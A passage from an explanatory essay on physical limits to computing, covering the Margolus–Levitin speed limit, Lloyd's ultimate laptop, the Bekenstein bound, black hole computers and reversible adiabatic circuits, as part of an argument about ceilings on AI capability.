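to reach a fully distinguishable state. Physicists already had a similar bound that used the spread in energy instead of the average. Because a system with a modest average energy can have an enormous spread, the older bound left open the possibility of arbitrarily fast change on a fixed energy budget. The new one ruled it out.

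The proof is short. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states with different energies. Each part has a phase, which turns like the hand of a clock at a rate proportional to that part's energy. If the part with energy Eₙ has weight pₙ, the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ [cos(Eₙt/ħ) − i sin(Eₙt/ħ)].

The two states are fully distinguishable when S(t) = 0, which requires the weighted sums of the cosines and of the sines both to be zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over all the parts makes the cosine and sine terms vanish, leaving 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), which rearranges to the theorem, t ≥ πħ/(2E).

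Lloyd's example of a bit flip that takes exactly this minimum time is a NOT operation on a qubit, a quantum system with two distinguishable states that serve as 0 and 1. The 0 state is an equal combination of a part with zero energy and a part with energy 2E, so the average energy is E. The 1 state combines the same parts, but with the sign of the second reversed. The phase of the zero-energy part stays fixed, while the phase of the other rotates at 2E/ħ radians per second. After π ÷ (2E/ħ) = πħ/2E seconds, it has made half a turn, or π radians, which reverses the sign and changes the 0 to a 1. Another half turn brings back the 0. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all the systems that reach the bound exactly.

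### Operations per second

One flip every πħ/2E seconds is a rate of 2E/πħ flips per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. If all of a machine's mass counts as energy, the maximum rate is 2mc²/πħ. Since πħ equals h/2, this is 4mc²/h, four times Bremermann's figure. For one kilogram, it is 5.43 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, the speed of Lloyd's imagined one-kilogram computer. Bremermann's figure measures bits sent through channels, while the theorem's measures changes of state.

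A system that passes through a long series of different states can go only half as fast as one that flips back and forth. For a repeating cycle of N states, Margolus and Levitin derive a minimum time per step of

(N − 1)/N × h/2E.

The minimum time a quantum system takes to move from one distinguishable state to the next is h/4E when it cycles between two states, and approaches h/2E when it cycles through very many. Here h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its ground state. From this, Margolus and Levitin conclude that adding one joule to a computer can never raise its speed by more than about 3 × 10³³ operations per second.

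The machine has this energy but need not use it up. The theorem describes an isolated system, whose energy stays constant, so in principle the same joule can drive flips indefinitely. Landauer's limit applies separately if the machine erases information.

Dividing the energy among more processors does not raise the maximum number of operations per second. One logic gate with a joule of energy can flip a bit 6 × 10³³ times per second. If a thousand gates share that joule equally, each can flip a bit 6 × 10³⁰ times per second, so the total is the same. In general, N gates that each have energy E/N can together perform N × 2(E/N)/πħ = 2E/πħ operations per second. Only more energy raises this total, although parallel hardware may suit a particular program better.

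Ordinary chips run far below the bound. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) attributes this to the millions of electrons that move in each logic operation. According to the same paper, quantum computers reach the bound, but only if E counts just the energy of the interactions that carry out the operations. If E also included the energy in the apparatus's mass, they would be far below the bound too.

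### Computing without reaching distinguishable states

Deriving a limit on computing from the theorem requires assuming that every useful step ends in a state fully distinguishable from the one it started in. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this assumption can fail. He described a quantum computer that carries out any number of logic gates while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states.

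Jordan's machine, based on a design by Richard Feynman, has a clock register that records which step it has reached. Fixed interactions between its parts advance the clock and apply the matching gate at the same time. Because the clock is a quantum system, it can be in a superposition of many readings. For a computation of G gates, Jordan starts the clock spread over about G readings, all within a stretch of do-nothing steps before the computation begins. The spread then moves forward like a wave. When it advances by one reading, the new state still overlaps almost completely with the old one, so no measurement can reliably tell them apart. The machine reaches a fully distinguishable state only when the wave has moved by its own width, which is about G steps. More do-nothing steps at the end leave room for the whole wave to move past the last gate.

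The number of gates per second per unit of energy therefore grows in proportion to G and has no upper limit. The exact time when any one gate acts is very uncertain, but the timings are correlated, so the gates still act in the right order. In a worked example, Jordan calculated that a final measurement would find the computation complete at least 88 percent of the time.

*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a smaller example. A machine reads a long string of 0s and 1s and must name a number, either 0 or n, that is not the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2n. A conventional computer flips bits in its memory as the 1s arrive. For each 1, Sinitsyn's machine turns a single qubit 1/n of the way to a full flip, which takes 1/n of the time of a full flip at the same field strength. Remainders of 0 and n leave the qubit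 pointing in opposite directions, so the final measurement always correctly rules out one of them, even though the directions in between can't be reliably distinguished. Sinitsyn estimated that trapped-ion qubits could already process strings of about 10,000 digits with a 10 percent chance of error.

Jordan did not conclude that computers could be infinitely fast. If the interactions in his machine have a fixed strength, increasing G reduces the energy the machine needs to run at a given speed but does not make it faster. Making it run ever faster on a fixed amount of energy would require interactions that grow stronger at least in proportion to G, and he left open whether another design could avoid this. He also did not know whether such a machine could withstand noise.

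The theorem still holds, and it still limits the speed of conventional digital computers, including the chips that run today's AI models, because they move to a fully distinguishable state at every logical step. Jordan argued that a speed limit for quantum computers needs further assumptions, such as a maximum density of qubits and a maximum signal speed. The 2017 review *Quantum speed limits* adopts his point that energy alone is not enough to set a limit.

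Those extra assumptions can give a stricter limit than the energy bound. In a kilogram of carbon, about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms sit roughly 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters apart, and light takes 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between neighbors. If each atom held one qubit and completed one operation in that time, the kilogram would perform about 10⁴⁴ operations per second, about one five-millionth of the Margolus–Levitin figure. Jordan's objection therefore changes the grounds for P1 but does not loosen the limit for a computer built of ordinary atoms.

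### Searches that no computer can finish

Even a computer at Bremermann's limit would fail at some tasks that are easy to describe, such as finding a 512-bit encryption key by trying every possibility. A computer with the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, would perform about 8 × 10⁷⁴ steps per second. If it tried one key per step, it could test all 2²⁵⁶ (about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷) possible 256-bit keys in under two and a half minutes. But there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ possible 512-bit keys, and testing them all would take roughly 10⁷² years.

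Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so faster hardware only slightly increases the key length a computer can search. The Margolus–Levitin bound is four times Bremermann's figure, which allows the computer to search keys two bits longer in the same time. Using a million Earth-mass computers would add about twenty bits.

Bremermann applied his limit to games, images and mathematical proofs. He calculated that a computer the size of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process no more than about 10⁹³ bits. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, by an estimate he took from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, and a grid of 100 by 100 black or white cells has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ patterns. He concluded that "sheer data processing quantity" would not solve such problems and that people would have to find cleverer methods.

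Bremermann's calculation rules out exhaustive search, but other methods can solve some problems. Chess programs beat the best human players after examining a minute fraction of the possible games, and image recognition software handles pictures with far more than 10,000 pixels. The calculation therefore supports P3, the premise that computing bounds capability, only for tasks that have no shortcut. Designers of encryption try to create such tasks.

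The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby drew a similar lesson for the study of complex systems. *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (Fischer, 2018) quotes his rule that "Everything material stops at 10¹⁰⁰". Ashby asked what systems theorists should do, given that their resources are below that number and the problems they face are far above it.

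Ashby set a much higher limit in a 1965 journal entry, summarized in ashby.info's *Bremermann's limit*. He declared it physically impossible to select one item from more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁷. This is roughly the number of possibilities that a gram of matter could narrow down to one in a second at Bremermann's rate, if every bit it processed halved the number remaining. If it tried the possibilities one at a time, the same gram would get through only about 10⁴⁷ in that second.

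Problems that require processing more than 10⁹³ bits became known as transcomputational, or transcomputable. A circuit with only 309 on-off inputs has more than 10⁹³ possible input patterns, so no computer on Earth could test them all. Engineers instead test such systems with random inputs or with typical and critical cases.

Fischer objects to looser uses of the idea. The cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville had argued that no teacher could strictly control a class of 30 pupils, because if each brain had a billion possible states, the class would have 10²⁷⁰. Fischer shares Glanville's preference for less controlling teaching but rejects the calculation as a reason for it, since people learn and design without going through every possibility. He notes that human chess players consider only a few moves, while a computer may evaluate millions of lines of play.

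## Lloyd's ultimate laptop

The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how fast a computer can flip its bits, but a computer also has to store and move them. In his 2000 paper, Lloyd, a researcher at MIT, worked out the limits on all three for an imagined machine he called the ultimate laptop. It has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter, about the size of a conventional laptop, and it runs as fast and stores as much as physics allows. Lloyd assumed that the operator has complete control over every particle inside and asked what limits would remain, without giving a design for the machine.

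### Energy limits speed

If all the laptop's mass counts as energy, it has 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the Margolus–Levitin bound limits it to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

An ordinary laptop has as much energy per kilogram, but nearly all of it is locked up in the mass of its atoms and does no computing. To reach the bound, the ultimate laptop must convert all its mass into usable energy. Nuclear fusion converts less than one percent of its fuel's mass, and experimenters have seen complete conversion only when matter meets antimatter. Lloyd assumes that protons and neutrons can also turn entirely into radiation, since matter that fell into a black hole could come out that way.

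### Entropy limits memory

Because each bit of unknown value adds k ln 2 to a system's entropy, the largest possible entropy divided by k ln 2 gives the largest possible memory. Calculating that entropy exactly for a kilogram of matter in a liter would take a complete theory of elementary particles and gravity, which physicists do not have. Lloyd estimates it by treating the contents of the laptop as hot radiation, much as cosmologists treat the early universe. Light that fills a volume V at temperature T has energy

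E = π²V(kT)⁴ / 15ħ³c³.

Setting E to 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules and V to one liter gives a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvins. The entropy of such radiation is 4E/3T, or 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 converts this to about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. At this temperature the typical wavelength is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ meters. The liter contains about 7 × 10²⁸ cubes of that width, so each cube holds about 300 bits.

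The estimate includes only photons, the particles of light. Neutrinos and other low-mass particles would add little memory, because the entropy grows only as the fourth root of the number of particle types. With 10,000 times as many types, the laptop would store only ten times as many bits.

The temperature of 587 million kelvins describes the range of states available to the laptop's memory. While a program runs, the laptop is in exactly one of those states, and its operator knows which, so its actual entropy is zero despite the high temperature. Someone without that knowledge would see only a ball of plasma, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. He remarks that "packaging issues alone" make reaching the limit unlikely. The radiation would push on its container with a pressure of 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals, about a thousand times the pressure at the center of the Sun.

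### Size limits communication

If the laptop uses its whole memory, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second, or once every 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. In that time light travels about a tenth of the width of an atom. Light takes 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds to cross the machine, which is about ten centimeters wide, so each bit can flip about 10¹⁰ times before a signal from one side reaches the other.

The laptop therefore has to work in parallel, with each region completing billions of steps before a signal arrives from distant regions. Most of its speed would be useless on some problems. If every step of a calculation needed a result from the far side of the machine, the laptop could take only about three billion steps per second, roughly the clock rate of an ordinary laptop's processor.

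For work that must be done step by step, Lloyd suggests concentrating the energy in a few fast bits or making the machine smaller. A smaller machine performs as many operations per second and signals cross it sooner, but it has less memory. The laptop can shrink until it collapses into a black hole.

### The Bekenstein bound

One kilogram of matter becomes a black hole when compressed into a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ meters, more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton's. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from inside which light cannot escape. For one kilogram, the entropy formula gives 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 4,800 terabytes. Lloyd noted that this was not far from what existing computers could store.

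This figure is a special case of a limit that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. As Bekenstein (2005), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, states it, a system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy, in units of k, of at most

S ≤ 2πER/ħc.

The bound can be derived by imagining that the system is dropped into a black hole. The system's entropy disappears from view, so the black hole's entropy must rise by at least as much to satisfy the second law of thermodynamics. A black hole of mass M has entropy 4πGM²/ħc in the same units, where G is the gravitational constant. Adding energy E raises its mass by E/c² and its entropy by 8πGME/ħc³. The smallest black hole that could swallow the system has about the same radius, R = 2GM/c². Substituting this gives an increase of 4πER/ħc, so the system's entropy cannot have been larger than that.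 Bekenstein got half this figure by imagining the system placed at the horizon with as little energy as possible.

For a kilogram in a one-liter sphere, the Bekenstein bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. This is nearly 10¹¹ times Lloyd's estimate of the same machine's memory, so his estimate does not depend on the bound. If the kilogram were compressed to the radius of a black hole, the bound would be 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits.

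Physicists have argued for decades over what the bound covers. *The Bekenstein Bound* (Page, 2018) reviews the debate and gives counterexamples for many ways of defining the system, its radius, its energy and its entropy. In one, thin conducting walls divide a sphere into n nested shells, and a single photon can be in any of them. Adding shells increases the number of possible states but barely changes the photon's energy, so with enough shells the entropy exceeds the bound. Bekenstein replies that the walls are part of the system, and that the mass of the charged particles they need to confine the light raises the bound far above the photon's entropy.

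A harder problem is that quantum systems have no sharp edge. The electron in a hydrogen atom has a tiny chance of being arbitrarily far from the nucleus, so no finite sphere contains the whole atom. In 2008 Horacio Casini found definitions of entropy and of the product ER that avoid this, and Page reports that mathematicians have since rigorously proved the version of the bound that uses them.

The proof of the Bekenstein bound does not establish it as a general limit on information, and Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call that interpretation "folklore rather than established fact". They modeled a sender who can use all of space and an accelerating receiver who can see only part of it. Ordinary bits and qubits obeyed the bound. Zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource useful for tasks such as identifying a quantum state, obeyed it only if the model also restricted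 the sender's space and energy. This exception therefore does not let a memory made of ordinary bits exceed the bound.

Under relativity, a user who flies off at great acceleration and returns ages less than the computer left behind, and so waits less time for an answer than the computer takes to produce it. But acceleration also makes empty space look hot to the user, which limits the gain. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, calculate that a user who can survive a temperature T gains at most a factor of exp(πkTτ/ħ) over a time τ on the user's own clock. At 300 kelvins, one second would allow a gain of about e to the power of 10¹⁴, so the limit is loose and rules out only infinite gains.

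### Computing with a black hole

A one-kilogram black hole could perform the same 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second as the liter of radiation, but with far fewer bits. Each bit would flip in about 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds, and a signal would need about a fifth of that time to travel around the horizon. Every bit could therefore interact with every other during a single operation, so the machine would be fully serial.

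A laptop compressed into a black hole would not last long, because black holes lose energy through the radiation Stephen Hawking discovered, and small ones evaporate fastest. Lloyd estimates a lifetime of about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, enough for 10³² operations. A simpler formula in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, which Lloyd wrote with Michele Reilly in 2025, gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds. The earlier estimate is shorter because it accounts for many kinds of particle carrying energy away. The lifetime grows with the cube of the mass. By the simpler formula, a black hole that took a year to evaporate would weigh about 70,000 metric tons, and one with the mass of the Sun would last 2 × 10⁶⁷ years.

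The operator would program such a machine by encoding the input in the matter that forms the black hole, then read the answer from the radiation. This works only if the radiation carries the information back out. In Hawking's original calculation, the radiation is completely random and the information is lost, which contradicts quantum mechanics. *Black Holes beyond General Relativity* (2026) describes more recent calculations that reproduce the pattern quantum mechanics requires, in which the radiation's entanglement rises during the first half of the evaporation and then falls. According to *Black Holes are about Quantum Information* (2026), such results leave open the possibility that the information survives. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) reports hints that it does but calls the question "heavily debated and inconclusive".

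Even if the information comes out, it may be practically impossible to read. The useful part emerges only after half the black hole's lifetime, and recovering it requires measuring all the radiation emitted up to that point. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* cites arguments that a black hole scrambles its contents so thoroughly that unscrambling them would be like breaking a strong code.

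Errors are a further obstacle because a one-kilogram black hole performs far more operations during its life than it has bits in which to record mistakes. The same paper estimates that such a black hole could tolerate only about one error in 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and concludes that programming one may be physically intractable.

*Can we debug the Universe?* (2009) raises the more basic objection that if a black hole counts as a computer merely because its state changes, then so does a chair. Lloyd's stricter test is whether someone can prepare the system so that its natural behavior runs a chosen program. Many simple physical systems pass, but he leaves open whether a black hole would.

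Lloyd's example of a borderline case is a collision between two heavy atomic nuclei in a particle accelerator. It lasts about 10⁻²⁵ seconds, long enough for roughly 10⁴ operations on 10⁴ bits. Physicists could choose its starting state, but nobody would expect it to handle ordinary tasks such as word processing.

### Errors and the output of a star

The liter of radiation avoids the disputed theory of black holes, but its errors have to be corrected. Correcting a randomly flipped bit means erasing information about the error, so Landauer's limit applies. At the laptop's temperature, that limit, kT ln 2, is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit erased, about two million times its value at room temperature.

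Lloyd assumes that the laptop removes errors by radiating heat from its surface. A one-liter cube at 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvins radiates 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts. At 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per error, the laptop can remove about 7 × 10⁴⁰ errors per second. Since it performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, it overheats if more than about one operation in 10¹⁰ produces an error.

Even at that error rate, the laptop would need about as much power as the Sun puts out, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. To match what the laptop gives off, a power supply would have to replace the energy of the laptop's entire mass in less than a nanosecond. Without a supply, the laptop would radiate its energy away in about 0.2 nanoseconds, after at most about 10⁴¹ operations. Storing the errors would not help for long either, because they would fill the memory in under half a nanosecond.

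Better cooling could not raise the tolerable error rate much. Even if every bit in the laptop streamed outward at the speed of light, only about 10⁴¹ bits could leave per second, which is close to the rate for radiation.

The power needed would fall in proportion to the error rate. To run on the 21 million watts that the Frontier supercomputer uses, the laptop could make only about one error in 10²⁹ operations, and its container would have to stop all other heat from escaping. Nobody knows how to control matter at hundreds of millions of kelvins with nearly that precision. Quantum computers work at low energies and temperatures because their builders need control. No known method could sustain the maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and Lloyd himself concluded that the heat from correcting errors was a reason to run the laptop more slowly.

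The original calculation also counted only one bit per error, which is too few because identifying the failed operations takes information as well. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* puts the entropy per operation at about ε log(1/ε), where ε is the chance of an error. When ε is one in 10¹⁰, this is more than 30 bits per error. At that rate, the laptop could tolerate only about one error in 3 × 10¹¹ operations for the same power.

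Gravity may cause errors that no engineering can prevent. Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005), in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, start from the idea that no clock can be perfectly accurate, because a more accurate clock needs more mass, and too much mass in one place becomes a black hole. Imperfect timing gradually spoils quantum states, and the machine can remove the resulting errors no faster than light can carry them out. They calculate that this lowers the laptop's maximum speed to about 10⁴⁷ operations per second, or 10⁴² if it works serially. Their argument relies on ideas about quantum gravity that no experiment has confirmed. If they are right, Lloyd's upper bound is several thousand times too high.

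### A kilogram of ordinary matter

Lloyd also considered a computer whose atoms stay intact. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and experimenters had already stored single bits on individual nuclei and atoms. Electric and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons would carry out about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, for a total of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

A chemical bond has an energy of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and the Margolus–Levitin bound allows that much energy to flip a bit about 10¹⁵ times per second. At that energy per atom, 10²⁵ atoms use less than two million of the kilogram's 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which is why the machine is so much slower than the ultimate laptop.

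| | Radiation in one liter | Black hole | Ordinary matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, in bits | 2 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Operations per second | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |
| Flips per bit while a signal crosses | 10¹⁰ | about 0.2 | about 3 × 10⁵ |

The ultimate laptop has about two million times the memory of a computer made of ordinary matter and about 50 billion times the speed. Lloyd therefore expected engineers to get closer to the memory limit than the speed limit. Gambini and his colleagues' correction barely affects the ultimate laptop, because each operation uses so little energy.

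Getting data in and out would be a serious problem. At 10¹² bits per second, reading or writing 10²³ bits one after another would take 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years. All 10²⁵ bits in the kilogram would take about 320,000 years. Using such a memory would require a huge number of parallel connections, which would take up some of the mass.

Heat would also be a problem. By Landauer's limit, the one-kilogram machine would give off at least three billion watts if it ran at room temperature and made one error in 10¹⁰ operations. That is about the output of three large nuclear power stations. If it erased one bit in every operation, as conventional logic roughly does, the minimum would be 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even the modest version would therefore need reversible computing and very rare errors.

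### What an upper bound can establish

The figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second is an upper bound on the speed of a one-kilogram conventional digital computer. It does not show that any such computer could run that fast, just as the speed of light does not show how fast a car can go. Lloyd wrote near the start of his paper that "there is no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained". *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, cites his figures for speed and memory but describes its point as "qualitative": every physical system has some finite limit.

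For the ceiling argument, this supports P1 and leaves P4 open. The bound is consistent with a true maximum of 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a machine that someone could build, or of 10²⁵. People who expect rapid AI growth can misuse the figure as easily as skeptics can, because a distant upper bound does not prove either that engineers can reach the levels below it or that a nearer obstacle exists.

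The speed of the ultimate laptop follows from the machine's energy and the requirement that each step end in a distinguishable state. The lower figure for ordinary matter also assumes intact atoms, one bit per nucleus and operations at chemical energies. Including a realistic error rate and a way to remove heat would lower it further. Each added assumption brings the limit closer to something people might build, but also makes it less permanent, because a new kind of hardware could violate the assumption without violating any law of physics.

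## Reversible computing as a way past Landauer's limit

Landauer's limit sets the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, but a computer does not have to erase bits to calculate. A reversible computer uses only steps that it can also run backward, so it loses no information. If engineers can build such machines, the number of bits a joule can erase does not cap the number of operations it can support, and P1 needs other grounds.

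### A gate that loses nothing

An operation is logically reversible if its outputs always determine its inputs. AND is not reversible, but the Toffoli gate can compute it without losing information. The gate takes three bits, a, b and c, leaves a and b unchanged, and flips c if a and b are both 1.

| a, b, c before | a, b, c after |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
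| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

No two rows have the same outputs, so the outputs always identify the inputs. The gate also undoes itself, since applying it again reverses any flip of c. When c starts at 0, it ends up as a AND b. When c starts at 1, it ends up as the opposite, a NAND b, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND alone. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) notes that switching to Toffoli gates enlarges a circuit only by a constant factor. The same is true of the Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits if a third is 1.

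The difficulty with reversible gates is that they leave extra bits behind. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, whereas a Toffoli gate writes the result to a blank third bit and keeps both inputs. A program with billions of steps could leave billions of unwanted bits, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided.

### Computing, copying and running backward

Landauer considered a machine that kept a record of every step, but gave up on it because the record would soon fill the memory, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* In 1973 Bennett found a way to clear the record without erasing it. The machine runs the program in reversible steps and keeps all the leftover bits. It then copies the answer into a blank register, which is a one-to-one operation. Finally, it runs the program backward, which returns every leftover bit to 0 and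 leaves only the input and the copied answer.

Suppose a machine has to find out whether four input bits, a, b, c and d, are all 1. It has three scratch bits, x, y and z, and an answer bit, all starting at 0. If all four inputs are 1, the bits change as follows.

| Step | x | y | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Flip x if a and b are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Flip y if c and d are 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
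| 3. Flip z if x and y are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Flip the answer if z is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Repeat step 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Repeat step 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7. Repeat step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary circuit would need only three AND gates for this, but it would have to overwrite their outputs before the next problem, which would release heat. The reversible machine avoids that heat by running backward. It can also clear the inputs without erasure if it has another copy of them or can calculate them from the answer.

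Bennett's method roughly doubles the running time. Its memory use is a bigger drawback, because a program of N steps may need a record with N entries. A processor that takes a billion steps per second would add a billion entries to the record every second.

In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by spending more time. The program is split into stages, and the machine saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of its memory, after each one. To get through two stages, it runs stage 1, runs stage 2, and then runs stage 1 backward to clear the first checkpoint. These three runs leave only the second checkpoint. Treating each pair of stages as one longer stage and repeating the trick covers four stages in nine runs and eight stages in 27. Each doubling of the program's length triples the work but needs room for only one more checkpoint. The machine can also group more than two stages at a time, which takes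 less work but more memory. For a program of 1,024 stages, the options compare like this:

| Method | Stage runs | Most checkpoints held at once |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every checkpoint until the end | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| Nest in groups of 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| Nest in pairs | 59,049 | 11 |

In general, a program that uses N steps and M bits of memory can run reversibly in about N¹⁺ᵉ steps, where e can be as small as the designer likes, with memory proportional to M log N. A program with M bits of memory can pass through at most 2ᴹ states before repeating, so log N is at most M and the memory never needs to exceed roughly M². Another method needs hardly any extra memory but can take exponentially longer. Demaine and colleagues think these general-purpose conversions need too much time or memory. They add that on a machine with limited memory, storing extra bits only delays when the machine must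 erase them.

### Programs that convert cheaply

Many programs can be made reversible without an all-purpose conversion. Demaine and colleagues worked out how much time, memory and bit erasure particular algorithms require. Their model counts one unit of energy for each bit a program destroys. It also requires the program to restore the memory to its original state, apart from the answer, so a program can't lower its energy count by leaving unneeded bits in memory.

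Ordinary control steps need little extra memory to reverse. To run backward past an if-statement, a machine has to determine which branch it took. If the branch left the condition unchanged, the machine can test it again; otherwise it needs to store one bit. A loop needs at most enough bits to count its passes.

Breadth-first search, which explores a network outward from a starting point, can run without erasing anything in about the same time and memory as usual. Adding items to balanced trees and heaps, two standard data structures, can too. Algorithms that keep overwriting their own results are harder to convert. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, for example, finds the shortest route between every pair of points in a network by repeatedly replacing distances in a table with shorter ones. A fully reversible version has to keep the old values, so for V points its memory grows from about V² numbers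 to V³. With 1,000 points, that is a billion numbers instead of a million.

Demaine and colleagues found a semi-reversible version of a related method that uses a form of matrix multiplication. It takes about as much time and memory as the ordinary version but erases only 1/V as many bits, or a thousandth in this example. A program can therefore avoid most erasures without being fully reversible.

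### Charging slowly

A logically reversible program saves almost no energy on an ordinary chip, because the chip's circuits are not physically reversible. Nearly all chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which represents 1 or 0 by the presence or absence of electric charge on a small piece of circuit that acts as a capacitor. Charging a capacitor of capacitance C from a supply at voltage V draws CV² of energy. Half of it is stored, and the other half becomes heat in the resistance of the switch, however small that resistance is. Connecting the capacitor to ground later turns the stored half into heat too.

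Charging 2 femtofarads to 1.5 volts this way loses 2.25 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, nearly 800,000 times Landauer's limit. The loss occurs whether or not the program erases anything.

Adiabatic circuits avoid most of it by raising the supply voltage gradually. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) gives the calculation. If the voltage rises steadily over a time t, a constant current I = CV/t flows through the resistance R, and the heat is

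I²Rt = (RC/t) × CV².

This loss is 2RC/t times the ½CV² lost in an abrupt connection. If RC is one picosecond, the loss is 0.2 percent of that amount when the voltage takes a nanosecond to rise, and 0.02 percent when it takes ten. The formula holds only when t is much longer than RC. Lowering the voltage at the same pace returns the stored energy to the supply, again with a small loss. The supply is usually a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between the circuit and an inductor (a coil or similar device that stores energy while current flows). Engineers call it a power-clock because the rise and fall of its voltage also set the pace of the logic.

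To drain a capacitor gently, the supply has to start at the capacitor's voltage, so the circuit needs a record of whether the capacitor holds a 0 or a 1. Without that record, the circuit has to force the capacitor to a fixed voltage, which releases the charge abruptly. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible adiabatic ones, erasing a bit in such a gate dissipates the energy of a full CV² discharge instead of kT ln 2. Reversible logic can therefore save energy in practice, even in chips that are very far from Landauer's limit.

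### Slower machines in larger numbers

In an ideal adiabatic circuit, the heat per operation is proportional to speed. It can be written as af, where f is the number of operations per second and a is a constant of the circuit. The power that one device uses is the heat per operation multiplied by the operations per second, or af². If N devices share a power supply P, then

N × af² = P, so f = √(P/aN),

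and the total rate of computing is

N × f = √(PN/a).

Four times as many reversible devices running on the same total power must each run at half speed, but together they do twice as much work. Doing a hundred times the work on that power takes 10,000 times the hardware. Extra hardware can also be used to do the same work with less power. Hannah Earley, who studied the physics of reversible computers at Cambridge, says in an interview with von Hippel (2025), *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its power use to a quarter, so two such chips do the work of the original for half the power.

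Suppose that an ordinary circuit loses 100,000 times Landauer's limit per operation and that RC is one picosecond. By the same arithmetic, an adiabatic version with a rise time of one nanosecond would lose 200 times the limit. The rise time would have to exceed 200 nanoseconds for the loss to fall below the limit. At 200 nanoseconds, a given power supply would support 200 times as much computing as at one nanosecond, using 40,000 times as many devices.

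If a reversible computer runs on a fixed store of energy, such as a charged battery, slowing it down also increases the total amount of computing it can do, because each operation uses less energy. In the ideal model this total has no upper limit, but larger totals take ever longer to reach.

### What engineers have built

*SRC CSR white paper*, from the group of Michael Frank, an American specialist in reversible computing, traces adiabatic circuits to Boyd Watkins's work at the electronics company Philco-Ford in 1967. In 1993, Saed Younis and Tom Knight showed how to make CMOS logic fully adiabatic. Frank joined MIT's reversible-computing group as a doctoral student in 1995 and, with Knight, built general-purpose processors with adiabatic circuits. He later led a group at Sandia National Laboratories. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) describes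 one of his group's designs, which keeps every wire at a defined voltage and needs eight clock ticks per cycle, a third as many as a comparable earlier design.

DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programs that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. Part of the idea reached the market in AMD processors from 2012, which used conventional logic but recycled energy in the clock circuit. Demaine and colleagues cite a 24 percent saving from this recycling.

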